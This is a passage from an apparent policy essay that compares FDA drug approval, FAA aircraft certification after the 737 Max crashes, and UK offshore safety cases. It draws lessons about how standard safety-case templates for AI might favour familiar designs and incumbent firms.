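A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the real outcome. One of the best examples is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Prasad and Makary (2026) point out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that leukaemia deaths then changed so much that the effect is visible in national statistics.

The FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in 2021 because it reduced plaques in the brain, without relying on evidence that patients got better. Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024) use the controversy over that decision to argue that the FDA shapes innovation as well as judging individual products. If regulators accept plaque reduction as an endpoint, companies have a reason to look for drugs that remove plaques, while a drug that helps in some other way still needs a longer trial to show that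 patients benefit.

The hacking exercises in the AI template are also surrogates. Accepting them makes a safety case possible. But if they became the standard measure, developers could focus on lowering their models' scores, and a method that improved safety without lowering those scores would earn no credit.

Surrogates have become common in cancer drug approvals. The FDA created a special route for them in 1992, called accelerated approval. But RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a recent *JAMA* study, which found that most adult cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals that used a surrogate to extend a drug to new uses. The shorter trials have therefore often been used for drugs already on the market, which are incumbents' products.

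### New molecules and cautious firms

If the evidence standard is neutral about design, drugs should be free to differ. Many don't. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured how much each new drug candidate had in common with earlier ones, using a score that chemists apply to pairs of molecules:

similarity = substructures in both molecules / substructures in either molecule

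If two molecules had 50 different substructures between them and shared 41, their similarity score would be 0.82. Mevacor and Zocor, two drugs that lower cholesterol, have this score. More than 15% of new drug candidates scored above 0.8 against at least one earlier candidate.

Drugs that resemble earlier ones are more likely to be approved. In one study, a drug one standard deviation more novel than other candidates for the same disease was 24% less likely to win approval. Since about one candidate in ten succeeds, this is a drop from roughly 10% to 7.6%. The study can't show whether novel drugs worked less often or faced more doubtful reviewers, but most candidates fail long before a reviewer sees an application. Despite the risk, investors valued patents on the novel drugs about 10% more highly.

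To find out why firms passed up these drugs, the paper used the expansion of Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, to cover prescriptions. The expansion raised some firms' expected income more than others', depending on how long their existing drugs for the elderly would stay free of competition. The firms that gained more developed more drugs, and nearly all the extra ones were novel. The extra drugs were for patients of all ages, which suggests that the money mattered and not just the new demand from older patients. Firms that already had plenty of cash didn't change their drug development.

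Designs can end up similar even under a standard that doesn't reward similarity, because failed trials are so expensive that firms avoid risky drugs. Large firms can afford more failures, and novel drugs made up 56% of their candidates, compared with 47% at smaller firms. This contradicts the usual view that new ideas come from entrants. A barrier that kept out small drug companies might therefore reduce variety less than expected, although the average doesn't show how much the few small firms with the most unusual ideas contribute.

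*Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023, revised December 2024) gives another reason why drug companies pursue too little novelty. Novel candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later, and other firms can develop those drugs. The inventor therefore bears the risk of a new approach but shares the knowledge with competitors. The first developer of an unusual safety case is in a similar position if the regulator publishes it.

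### Advice for newcomers

In 2012 Congress created the Breakthrough Therapy designation, for drugs that treat serious conditions and show early signs of a substantial improvement over existing treatments. A company with the designation must meet the same legal standard for approval, but it gets intensive advice from senior FDA staff on how to design its trials, including which endpoints to measure and whether past patients can serve as the comparison group.

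Designated drugs are promising by definition, so a simple comparison with other drugs would overstate the programme's effect. Chandra and colleagues instead used statistical matching to find drugs from before 2012 that would probably have qualified. They compared the change over time in this group with the change among drugs that did not qualify. In the final version of the study (2026), they estimate that the programme reduced clinical development time by 23%. Based on the earlier paper's figures, that saves a company more than $5 million in the last phase of trials alone.

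The least experienced firms gained most. This fits Rogers's finding that newcomers to medical devices suffer from not knowing the process, and it suggests that a regulator can pass on some of that knowledge by talking to them. Trials also became simpler, so part of the saving came from dropping work that the FDA didn't need. Similar advice could help AI developers with unusual designs that no template fits. However, it takes up senior staff time, and Congress gave the FDA no extra money for the programme.

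The study found no increase in reported harms per patient. One of its authors worked at the FDA, which had an interest in the result, but counting harms per patient is sound because doctors may prescribe a breakthrough drug more widely. CSPI (2026) cites less reassuring research, which found that drugs approved through faster routes between 1997 and 2014 had 38% more changes to their safety labels after approval than other drugs. Most of that period came before the Breakthrough designation, and those routes included shorter reviews and surrogate endpoints. The two findings are compatible if good advice saves time more safely than a quicker review of the evidence does.

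Since June 2025 the FDA has offered National Priority Vouchers to selected companies, promising decisions in one to two months instead of the standard 10 to 12. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program* reports concerns about the programme's transparency and legal basis, and CSPI doubts that reviewers will have enough time. Political clout made no consistent difference to ordinary reviews, but it could more easily affect a programme with unclear rules for choosing companies.

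### A template for copies

Generic drugs have the strictest template. Under a 1984 law, a company can file an abbreviated application showing that its product contains the same active ingredient as an approved drug and that the body absorbs it in the same way, instead of repeating the original trials. This opens the market to firms that could never have paid for those trials, but it can't add new designs, because a product with a different molecule wouldn't qualify. By contrast, devices on the 510(k) route need only be substantially equivalent to an earlier device, so they could change over several generations into something new.

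The generic route therefore shows that new sellers can enter a market without adding variety. Buyers get lower prices, but every seller offers the same drug. An AI safety case template that cleared close copies of an accepted model would probably have the same effect, and each copy would have any hidden fault in the original.

Approval doesn't guarantee that a generic drug will reach the market. In November 2025, RAPS described an FDA study of competitive generic therapies, which are copies of drugs with little generic competition. The first maker can win a period without rivals, but loses it if it doesn't launch in time. Of 127 such products approved from 2018 to 2022, 83% were on sale within 75 days, while only half of other generics were on sale within six months.

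Incumbents can also delay copies of their drugs. If a company runs certain new clinical studies on its own drug, the FDA may be barred from approving abbreviated applications for three years. The agency explained the rules in guidance in March 2026, and RAPS's *PhRMA, Novartis weigh in on FDA’s 3-year exclusivity guidance* reports that the industry's trade group and Novartis both wanted further clarification.

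### One trial or two

Despite its drawbacks, the drug standard keeps out many products that don't work. Prasad and Makary, both senior FDA officials at the time, calculate that a single trial of a useless drug will favour it by chance one time in 40, while two independent trials will both favour it only about one time in 1,600. Companies test thousands of substances, so without this standard patients would be taking many drugs that have side effects but no benefit.

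A common standard also makes claims comparable. If one company measured survival and another measured how patients felt, doctors would struggle to choose between their drugs. But a comparison is reliable only if the control group is well chosen, and Prasad and Makary concede that critics have faulted the FDA for letting companies test new drugs against treatments that American doctors no longer use. An AI developer could mislead in the same way by comparing its system with an obsolete one.

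Their article announced that the FDA would now require one main trial by default, plus confirmatory evidence. They put the cost of such a trial at $30 million to $150 million and expect a surge in drug development. The change is smaller than it sounds, because Congress has allowed approval on one trial since 1997 (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*). Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one has been the most common number of studies behind a new drug since 2017, and worries that this weakens the evidence for safety and effectiveness. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former FDA officials also questioned how the agency developed and announced the policy.

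Requiring one trial instead of two should help small firms most, because they have the most trouble raising money. The effect on the variety of drugs is less certain. The confirmatory evidence can come from other drugs of the same class, from a related disease or from knowledge of how the drug works, so a drug that resembles earlier ones will have plenty of it and a truly new one may have little. Prasad and Makary add that the FDA may ask for more studies when a drug's mechanism is unclear. Two trials were equally expensive for familiar and unfamiliar drugs, so the new default could give familiar drugs an advantage they didn't have before.

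The FDA is also accommodating treatments that suit neither version. Some genetic diseases affect so few people that no company could enroll enough patients for a trial. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* reports that a few public comments on the agency's plans for rare diseases asked it to reconsider its focus on randomized trials. In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism framework" for treatments tailored to individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). Even a standard that is neutral about design requires enough patients to count, so the FDA needed a separate set of rules to admit treatments that have too few.

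## The history of aircraft certification

A company that stretches an airliner or gives it new engines can usually amend its existing certificate and show only that the changes meet the requirements. This gives established manufacturers a reason to keep old designs in production, whereas a drug company that changes a molecule has to run new trials. But airliners have become extremely safe while changing slowly, so aviation is the best evidence that similar designs can protect people.

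### How a maker obtains and amends a certificate

A manufacturer with a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. The aircraft must normally meet the rules in force on the day of application. The manufacturer and the agency agree on how to show compliance with each rule, and the manufacturer then does the analyses, ground tests and flight tests. The process typically takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a panel that the US transport secretary set up after two Boeing 737 Max crashes. Gipson (2021), in *Why plane certification still needs to be fixed*, puts the cost from first design to flight testing at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once issued, a certificate usually stays valid indefinitely, as Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

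FAA staff check only part of this work and delegate the rest to people authorized to act for the agency, many of them the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing had 1,399 of them when the Special Committee reported. The FAA delegates more to applicants it knows and trusts, so a newcomer can expect the agency to do more of the checking itself. A newcomer also has to hire someone to head its delegated unit who has at least five years' experience working with the FAA on similar projects. Inexperienced medical device firms had a similar disadvantage in Rogers's study.

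The rules for a derivative model depend on how the FAA classifies the change.

| Size of the change | What the maker must show |
|---|---|
| Substantial: so extensive that nearly the whole design needs checking again | The whole aircraft meets current rules, under a new certificate |
| Significant: alters the general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions behind the earlier approval | The changed and affected parts meet current rules, with some exceptions |
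| Not significant | The changed and affected parts meet current rules or, if adequate, older ones |

The exceptions cover current rules that would add little to safety or be impractical to meet. Parts that the change doesn't affect keep their old approval unless the change is substantial.

### The changed product rule

Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer needed a new certificate even to offer a different engine. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997) explains that this was a small burden while safety standards hardly changed. Once standards began to change quickly, anyone who altered an old aircraft might have to bring the whole aircraft up to current standards. This could discourage some manufacturers from changing old designs at all, even to make them safer. The FAA's predecessor therefore began to require a new certificate only for extensive changes. In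 1957 it relaxed the rule further for airliners, so that companies could replace piston engines with safer and more reliable turboprops.

The lenient rule also protected them when they changed an old design repeatedly. By 1997 the FAA had noticed a trend towards fewer new designs and more of these repeated changes. Each model might differ little from the one before but greatly from the first, as with predicate creep in medical devices. In the 1950s, after a company turned a popular single-engine plane into a twin by amending its certificate, the agency began requiring a new certificate for any change in the number of main engines. But most gradual changes had no such limit, and factories were still producing aircraft that did not have to meet many of the newer rules.

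The FAA responded in 2000 with the changed product rule, which made manufacturers apply the latest standards to significant changes as far as practicable. It took effect for airliners in December 2001. The agency did not try to stop derivatives, arguing in the Federal Register notice of the final rule that the level of safety mattered more than whether the certificate was new.

The rule was meant to limit what incumbents could do with old certificates, but it also raised costs for small outsiders because it covered supplemental type certificates, which let one company modify another's aircraft. The FAA first said that the rule would not significantly affect many small firms, then decided that it could, and gave makers of smaller aircraft, engines and propellers an extra year to comply. According to the FAA's later response, one commenter claimed that compliance would cost more than $15,000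 per supplemental application. That is trivial for an airliner manufacturer but could matter to a workshop that sells one modification.

### The 737 as a test

The FAA certified the first 737 in December 1967. By 2020 it had amended the certificate 13 times, compared with 43 times for the Airbus A320 family. Boeing applied to certify the 737 Max 8 in January 2012 and listed 12 significant changes, including more powerful engines, longer nose landing gear and stronger wings. The FAA decided that these changes did not make the plane a new design. Boeing therefore had to show that the changed areas, and those affected by the changes, met the 2012 rules, with some exceptions. The rest of the plane kept the approval of an earlier model, the 737-800.

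The amended certificate saved Boeing from proving the unchanged parts again. The review still took five years, the short end of the usual range for a new certificate, so it saved less time than one might expect. Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the Max with little extra training. The FAA decided the training requirements separately, but Boeing's goal gave it another reason to make the new plane handle like the old one.

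The engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS extended a flight control system that had logged 200 million flight hours, and Boeing's list of changes included it under "system revisions". Boeing and the FAA assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognize a familiar fault and follow the existing checklist. FAA rules did not require tests that combined mechanical failures with human error. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

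The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new certificate would have made the Max safer, and the experts consistently said no. Many of them worked for Boeing or the FAA, and the committee's mandate was not to find fault, so their answer is not independent evidence. But it is plausible for MCAS. The software was new, so the FAA reviewed it, and both Boeing and the agency tested it in flight. Under a new certificate, the same reviewers would have examined the same function, probably with the same assumptions about pilots.

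The answer is less convincing for the cockpit as a whole. The Max kept an older system for alerting the crew to faults under an exception to the current rules, which would have been harder to justify for a new certificate. Congress later barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a more modern alerting system if the maker applied on or after 27 December 2020 (FAA, 2025).

The committee did find that reviewers should have looked harder at how changed parts worked with unchanged ones, and at what many changes together would demand of a crew. It warned that assumptions that were sound for an older system may not hold for an adapted one. According to Elias, other inquiries raised concerns about amended certificates, delegation and assumptions about how pilots react. The majority staff of the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by the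 company and weak oversight by the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

That deception matters because the depth of an FAA review depends partly on how fully the applicant discloses its changes and how it classifies them. An AI developer that revised an accepted safety case for its next model could likewise describe a major change as a minor one.

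### Reform after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress told the FAA to consider whether a type certificate should have an age limit, after which its owner could no longer amend it. The research organization Mitre studied the idea and found "no clear safety benefit", according to Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. Mitre proposed instead that regulators identify the rules most critical to safety and decide how far a manufacturer could negotiate its compliance with each one. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) reports that Mitre expected this approach to achieve a similar result at lower cost.

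Mitre runs a research centre for the FAA, so it was not fully independent of the agency. But a working group that also included regulators from Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan reached conclusions consistent with Mitre's. Another argument against an age limit is that it would block a small safety improvement to an old aircraft while allowing a dangerous change to a recent one.

The working group proposed a better way to address gradual change. The FAA would compare each new model with the design it originally certified, not with the previous model. A manufacturer could use a later design as the basis for comparison only after showing that the whole aircraft met the current rules without exceptions. An AI regulator could likewise compare each model with the last one it had examined in full.

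Writing such a rule has been slow. In July 2026, more than five years after Congress acted, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) was still recommending definitions. International regulators had objected that the committee's earlier definition of a "product level change" was imprecise and could lead to fewer changes being classed as significant. The committee agreed to simplify the definition.

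The smallest Max model showed that an amended certificate can take longer than a new one. The FAA (2026) approved the Max 7 in August 2026 after "almost a decade of extensive review". Testing took more than 1,000 hours, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*. The agency required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. Quartz attributes the delay to manufacturing problems, the anti-ice redesign and closer scrutiny. In January 2024 Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024) urged the FAA to reject Boeing's request to put the plane into service before fixing a known flaw, and Boeing withdrew the request.

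Boeing kept its advantage as an incumbent despite the wait for approval. It had already built about 30 Max 7s when approval came, but it had other models to sell while it waited. A start-up with 30 finished aircraft and no other income would probably have gone bankrupt.

The FAA approved the largest model, the Max 10, in October 2026 (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, notes that the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole Max fleet. According to the FAA, these include a synthetic measure of the angle at which the wing meets the air, which gives pilots a check on faulty sensors, and a way to silence false warnings. Because the models are so similar, Boeing can use improvements developed for one model on all the others.

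### Downer's case for stable designs

In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that this kind of gradual improvement made airliners safe, more than testing did. He starts from the FAA's requirement that a critical system fail less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this directly, engineers would have to run a single system without failure for more than 114,000 years. Running many copies at once would shorten the test, but not enough to make it practical.

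Engineers therefore install backups and calculate the chance that every copy fails together:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails

If each of two redundant components has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.00000001, or one in 100 million. But failures can share a cause. Birds fly in flocks, so a plane that hits one with its left engine may well hit another with its right. If one failure in every hundred disables both components, the chance of losing both is about one in a million, a hundred times higher than if failures were independent.

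Tests have a similar weakness, because nobody can be sure that they resemble real conditions in every way that matters. Technicians check whether an engine can survive a bird strike by firing dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. A small mismatch with real conditions hardly matters for most machines, but it can invalidate a claim that a system will fail only once in a billion hours.

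Even so, airliners have turned out about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer cites an estimate that a passenger taking one random flight a day would have to fly for 19,000 years to face an even chance of dying in a crash, or a risk of about one in ten million per flight.

Downer argues that regulators actually rely on the service record of similar aircraft rather than on the tests. They look at how those aircraft have performed over many millions of flights, check that the design changes should do no harm, and infer that the new model will be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers change their designs very cautiously, which Downer calls design stability. For example, they put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

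Stable designs help engineers make aircraft safer as well as predict how safe they will be. Investigators look for the fault behind each crash and near miss, and manufacturers correct it. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had built up at the corners of the windows, a problem that earlier pressure tests had not revealed. Many such lessons concern details like rivet spacing, so they remain useful only while the design stays much the same.

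Nuclear reactors lack these conditions. Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, about 400 commercial reactors were operating, built to many different designs. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined record would be only about a tenth of what is needed to prove the required reliability. Cowan treated the dominance of light-water reactors as a case of lock-in, but according to Downer's argument, reactors are still too varied for engineers to learn enough about one from the failures of others.

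If Downer is right, less design diversity can improve safety, and regulators have good reason to trust a familiar design more than an unfamiliar one with equally good test results. Newcomers also lack decades of experience with how their designs fail, which is a barrier that no change in paperwork could remove.

### How far the argument holds

Downer's main example of a design that broke with the past is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, with one fatal crash. Conventional airliners did at least ten times better. One crash is thin evidence; by standard statistical methods, it is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one crash in 9,000 flights and one in two million. Even the lower rate is worse than the one-in-ten-million risk for ordinary flights, although that figure measures a passenger's risk of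 death, not the frequency of crashes.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to novelty. Debris on the runway burst one of Concorde's tyres, which could happen to any aircraft. Downer points out that Concorde also housed several engines together, which the rules forbade for other airliners, and that this contributed to the accident. We can't separate the danger of new designs in general from the danger of this particular choice on the basis of a single case.

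The argument also depends on what counts as a cautious change. Downer cites research in which many engineers described the move to composites as radical, but he classifies it as cautious because the military had already tried them. If any innovation that succeeds can be called cautious afterwards, the theory is hard to disprove. The military example suggests that stable civil designs depended on others taking risks with unusual ones. A market in which every developer waited for proven technology would soon run out of improvements.

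The Max is a more serious difficulty. Its long service record was genuine, but it gave Boeing and the FAA too much confidence in a system whose function had changed. Because the aircraft shared a design, the mistake also affected all of them, and regulators grounded the whole Max fleet for 20 months. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, written after a panel blew off a Max 9 in January 2024, argues that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification", so safety depends on manufacturers' willingness to make expensive and cautious choices, and that Boeing's culture had changed for the worse. This is a reasonable reply, but it means a rule favouring familiar designs protects people only if the firms using it are also careful.

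Keeping designs stable has drawbacks even when it keeps aircraft reliable. Downer accepts that aircraft with the wings blended into the body might be cheaper to run and less harmful to the environment. The theory explains why existing designs are reliable and why replacing them is risky, but it doesn't show that the industry chose the best design to perfect.

AI could easily meet one of Downer's conditions, since a million copies of a model running continuously would accumulate a billion hours of use in six weeks. But that record would be less useful than an airliner's, because developers release new models every few months and a new model may have abilities the old one lacked. AI failures are also harder to count than plane crashes, because a user who follows subtly wrong advice may never find out it was wrong. And some users try to make AI systems misbehave, so a model that has been safe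 for a year may fail as soon as someone discovers a new trick.

Frontier AI is therefore widely used but changes often, so Downer's argument gives regulators only a weak reason to favour today's designs. The argument would be stronger for a model used unchanged for one task over several years, for example in a hospital, with someone investigating every error. A template could encourage such use by giving credit for a long record with an unchanged system. Giving the same credit to a new model merely because it was built in a familiar way would repeat the mistake that Boeing and the FAA made with MCAS.

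### Routes for unfamiliar aircraft

The FAA's special conditions for novel features must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules, and the agency cannot use them to raise standards generally. Since 1967 it has issued them formally and allowed the public to comment.

Special conditions let an applicant seek approval for an aircraft that doesn't resemble an earlier one. They can also be temporary, since the general rules may later cover the same feature. In 1969 the FAA updated its small-aircraft rules to cover turboprops, and in 1980 a company that fitted turboprops to a 1964 design followed the updated rules. Established manufacturers also benefit from special conditions. Elias notes that the FAA increasingly relies on them for cockpit automation and cybersecurity, which are common concerns in new versions of ordinary airliners.

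The drawback is that an applicant may have to design an aircraft before it knows what the FAA will require. Electric air taxis, which take off vertically and are mostly developed by new companies, are a current example. The Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* explains that developers must comply with special conditions before the FAA will certify these aircraft. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, the subcommittee's chairman said that nobody yet had a certified aircraft, and manufacturers complained that the FAA had not identified clear standards for novel designs, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Stern found that companies making the first medical device of its kind faced the same uncertainty.

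Regulation may not be the main cause of the delay, since these companies are also trying to make new batteries, motors and control systems work together. In 2023, China's regulator certified a pilotless two-seater made by EHang. If such aircraft fly there for years before American regulators approve anything similar, their accident record will show whether American caution was worthwhile.

Small aircraft offer a more direct test of goal-based rules. In 2017, new FAA rules took effect that replaced many prescriptive requirements for small airplanes with performance-based ones. Applicants now propose how to meet each safety objective, often by using an industry standard that the FAA has accepted. A company designing an airplane with an electric motor or an unusual wing should no longer have to fit requirements written for older designs.

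Nobody seems to have checked whether the rewrite brought in more companies or more kinds of aircraft. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2020 that the FAA had no measures of the rewrite's effects and no plan to develop any. Officials and some companies predicted that safety would improve and gave examples of technologies that would benefit. Most small aircraft in use had been approved under the old rules, so accident statistics would take years to show a difference.

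The FAA has also been slow to adapt its other guidance. In July 2026 the rulemaking committee was still asking the agency to account for the performance-based approach in its advice on changed products. The Special Committee had recommended wider use of performance-based rules but acknowledged that compliance with them can be harder to define, an uncertainty that may burden newcomers most.

### Why there are so few airliner makers

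Certification is only one reason Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. In its 2000 notice, the FAA said that the enormous cost of developing and manufacturing sophisticated aircraft was pushing companies towards derivatives of existing models. A manufacturer must pay for factories, suppliers and a worldwide repair network before it sells many planes. Airlines also save money by flying one family of aircraft, because their pilots and mechanics need less retraining.

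The Canadian company Bombardier shows how much these other costs matter. Its C Series, an entirely new airliner, was certified in Canada, Europe and the United States in 2015 and 2016. But the programme had strained the company's finances so badly that it needed a billion dollars from the government of Quebec. Bombardier could not afford to build and sell the aircraft alone, and in 2018 it gave Airbus control of the C Series without receiving any cash for it.

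Government money has also determined who could compete. Airbus entered the market in the 1970s and took on established American manufacturers with the help of loans from European governments. The World Trade Organization later found that both Airbus and Boeing had received improper subsidies. Airbus's success suggests that a well-funded newcomer can get through certification.

Certification probably has a stronger effect on design. A company that can develop a derivative for a few billion dollars and keep most of its old approval needs a very good reason to design a new aircraft. Cheaper certification of new designs would reduce the advantage of derivatives, but development costs, pilot training and the fear of crashes would still favour them.

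## The record of industries that already use safety cases

Britain has the longest record with safety cases. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal ones to its nuclear industry in 1965, and offshore oil and gas followed in the 1990s. Regulators in both industries accepted very different designs under the same goal-based rules. The effect on new firms is much less clear, because nobody has compared market entry with and without these rules, as Rogers did for medical devices.

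### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every platform and the owner of every drilling rig submit a safety case. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, enforced this requirement from 1993.

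The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a test that takes cost into account. HSE's specialists question the case and send the operator written notes about problems. The most serious problems block acceptance until the operator resolves them. Once accepted, the case becomes law for that installation, and running the installation any other way is an offence (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*), so the operator in effect writes its own prescriptive rules.

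This left operators free to solve similar problems differently. One operator feared that a pipe carrying oil or gas up to its platform might fail, so it moved the living quarters to a new structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. On another platform, the main gas pipeline ran right beside the living quarters, but moving either would have cost too much for the risk involved. Its operator instead strengthened the blast walls and pipe supports and fitted an automatic pressure-release system. By contrast, a 1989 regulation required all operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines.

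The freedom was less useful to owners of drilling rigs. They told researchers that the regime dealt with the hazards of production platforms, and that many of these hazards had nothing to do with drilling. One owner complained about having to write separate cases for rigs of identical design. A rule that names no technology can still suit one kind of design best if it was written with a particular accident in mind.

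HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing offshore installations by the deadline in November 1995, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It accepted many of them only after the operator promised major improvements. HSE had received only 13 cases for new designs by March 1995, so the early record provides little evidence of how the regime treated unfamiliar designs.

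### Cost and small operators

The best cost figures come from HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), for which Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies. It put the industry's cost at £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast.

Companies spent most of the money on the installations. The 19 companies that supplied figures spent £971 million between 1992 and 1995. About £780 million paid for physical changes, such as refuges where crews could shelter from a fire, and £134.5 million paid for preparing safety cases. If the rest of the industry divided its spending the same way, a case for an existing installation cost roughly half a million pounds on average. This estimate is probably too low, because most companies left out their managers' time. Even so, as with the 510(k) route,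 a standard template could have reduced only the cost of preparing the cases, which was the smaller part of the spending.

Managers saw the paperwork as a particular problem for smaller companies. Three small companies couldn't take part in the survey because their managers were too busy, so the firms most likely to struggle are missing from the results. A few of the very largest oil and gas companies saw their experience with safety cases as a competitive advantage in other countries. These are only interview answers, but they fit the theory that a fixed cost burdens big firms less and that experience with a process is worth money.

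Some operators left. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the rig's risks were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it, so the owner withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. In a 2003 review, the consultancy Vectra found one or two instances where companies reportedly could no longer operate profitably. The rig's departure looks like the regime working as intended, and neither example involves a new entrant.

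In 2005 HSE replaced the original requirement for a new case every three years with a single case for the life of the installation, which the operator reviews every five years. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that this reduced the number of submissions for a typical platform over 25 years from 16 to 6. The change mainly helped companies that already had an accepted case, since a newcomer still had to write its first one.

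New European rules in 2015 required 72 companies to revise the safety cases for 320 installations. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) puts the cost at about £43 million, or £134,000 per installation. The review, written for HSE, states that the changes did not affect small or micro businesses. However, four of the 27 people who answered its industry survey said their organization had fewer than 50 employees, though some of them may have worked for trade associations.

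Twenty of the 21 respondents who answered the question agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards. That is impressive support from people who have to pay for the system, but most of them represented companies that had already met its requirements. HSE did not survey firms that had stayed out of the North Sea, and it acknowledged that the industry had helped to design the regime.

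### How a free form hardens

The law let operators make their own safety arguments, but they soon learned what HSE wanted to see. In its first round of assessments, the agency gave priority to 61 "exemplar" cases. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* reported that feedback on these would help operators prepare later ones. Such feedback can turn an optional example into an expected template. But HSE took at least one exemplar from every operator, so the largest companies did not set the pattern alone.

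Inspectors now work from standard forms too. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* provides separate guides for subjects such as diving and electrical systems. In Burger's survey, one company counted the templates as a benefit of the new rules, while one inspector warned that assessment could turn into a checklist. Both could be right, since newcomers can learn from a published form what inspectors will ask, but inspectors may be tempted to ask nothing else.

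Safety cases have also grown longer. According to Wilkinson, HSE's inspectors pressed for great detail early on because they needed something specific to enforce. Cases for some older nuclear plants ran to thousands of separate documents. By 2019 some offshore cases exceeded 1,000 pages, and companies complained that duplication had increased and that workers were put off reading them. Duplication within a case does not show that operators copied one another's arguments, and HSE's reviews did not measure such copying.

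Managers' most common fear in 1995 was a return to prescriptive rules. New regulations on fire and explosion, which came with an approved code of practice, worried them more than the safety case itself. In 2019 an inspector listed unintended effects of the latest rules, including more prescriptive requirements within safety cases. Goal-based regimes seem to gain specific requirements over time, which suits firms whose existing designs already meet them.

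Numerical evidence can favour familiar designs. Many offshore safety cases rely on quantitative risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of individual parts into an overall risk of death. Engineers have plenty of data on ordinary valves, but Wilkinson doubts that it applies well to the very large, individually made valves on some platforms. A developer who uses an unusual component therefore finds it harder to produce a credible risk estimate, even if the component is better.

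### Cases that defend a finished design

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. It had an up-to-date safety case, which the military had outsourced in 2004 and 2005, about 35 years after the Nimrod first entered service.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009). In a later speech on its findings, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had produced a large amount of paper calling it safe "when manifestly it was not", and had missed obvious risks. He blamed a culture of "paper safety". Contractors wrote long, obscure documents with little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and auditors checked only whether everyone had followed the process.

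Two of the other faults he listed are relevant to familiar designs. The military's safety cases started by assuming the system was safe, and they ignored problems of age. That assumption is easier to make about an aircraft with decades of service than about a new one. If reviewers look only for confirmation that an old design is safe but require proof for a new one, the incumbent will find the same form of safety case easier to complete. The Nimrod is only one aircraft, so it can't show how common this is, and it had no competitor waiting for approval.

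The Review recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would start from what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Some AI researchers have since suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. That might expose a bad argument for a familiar system, but an entrant would also have to respond to a second document.

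The offshore industry had a milder form of the same problem. HSE found that some cases for new platforms arrived too late for its comments to affect the design. Engineers work out the details only as the design progresses, so a detailed case will almost inevitably be late. HSE's 2005 reform therefore required companies to notify it of a design much earlier, before writing the full case.

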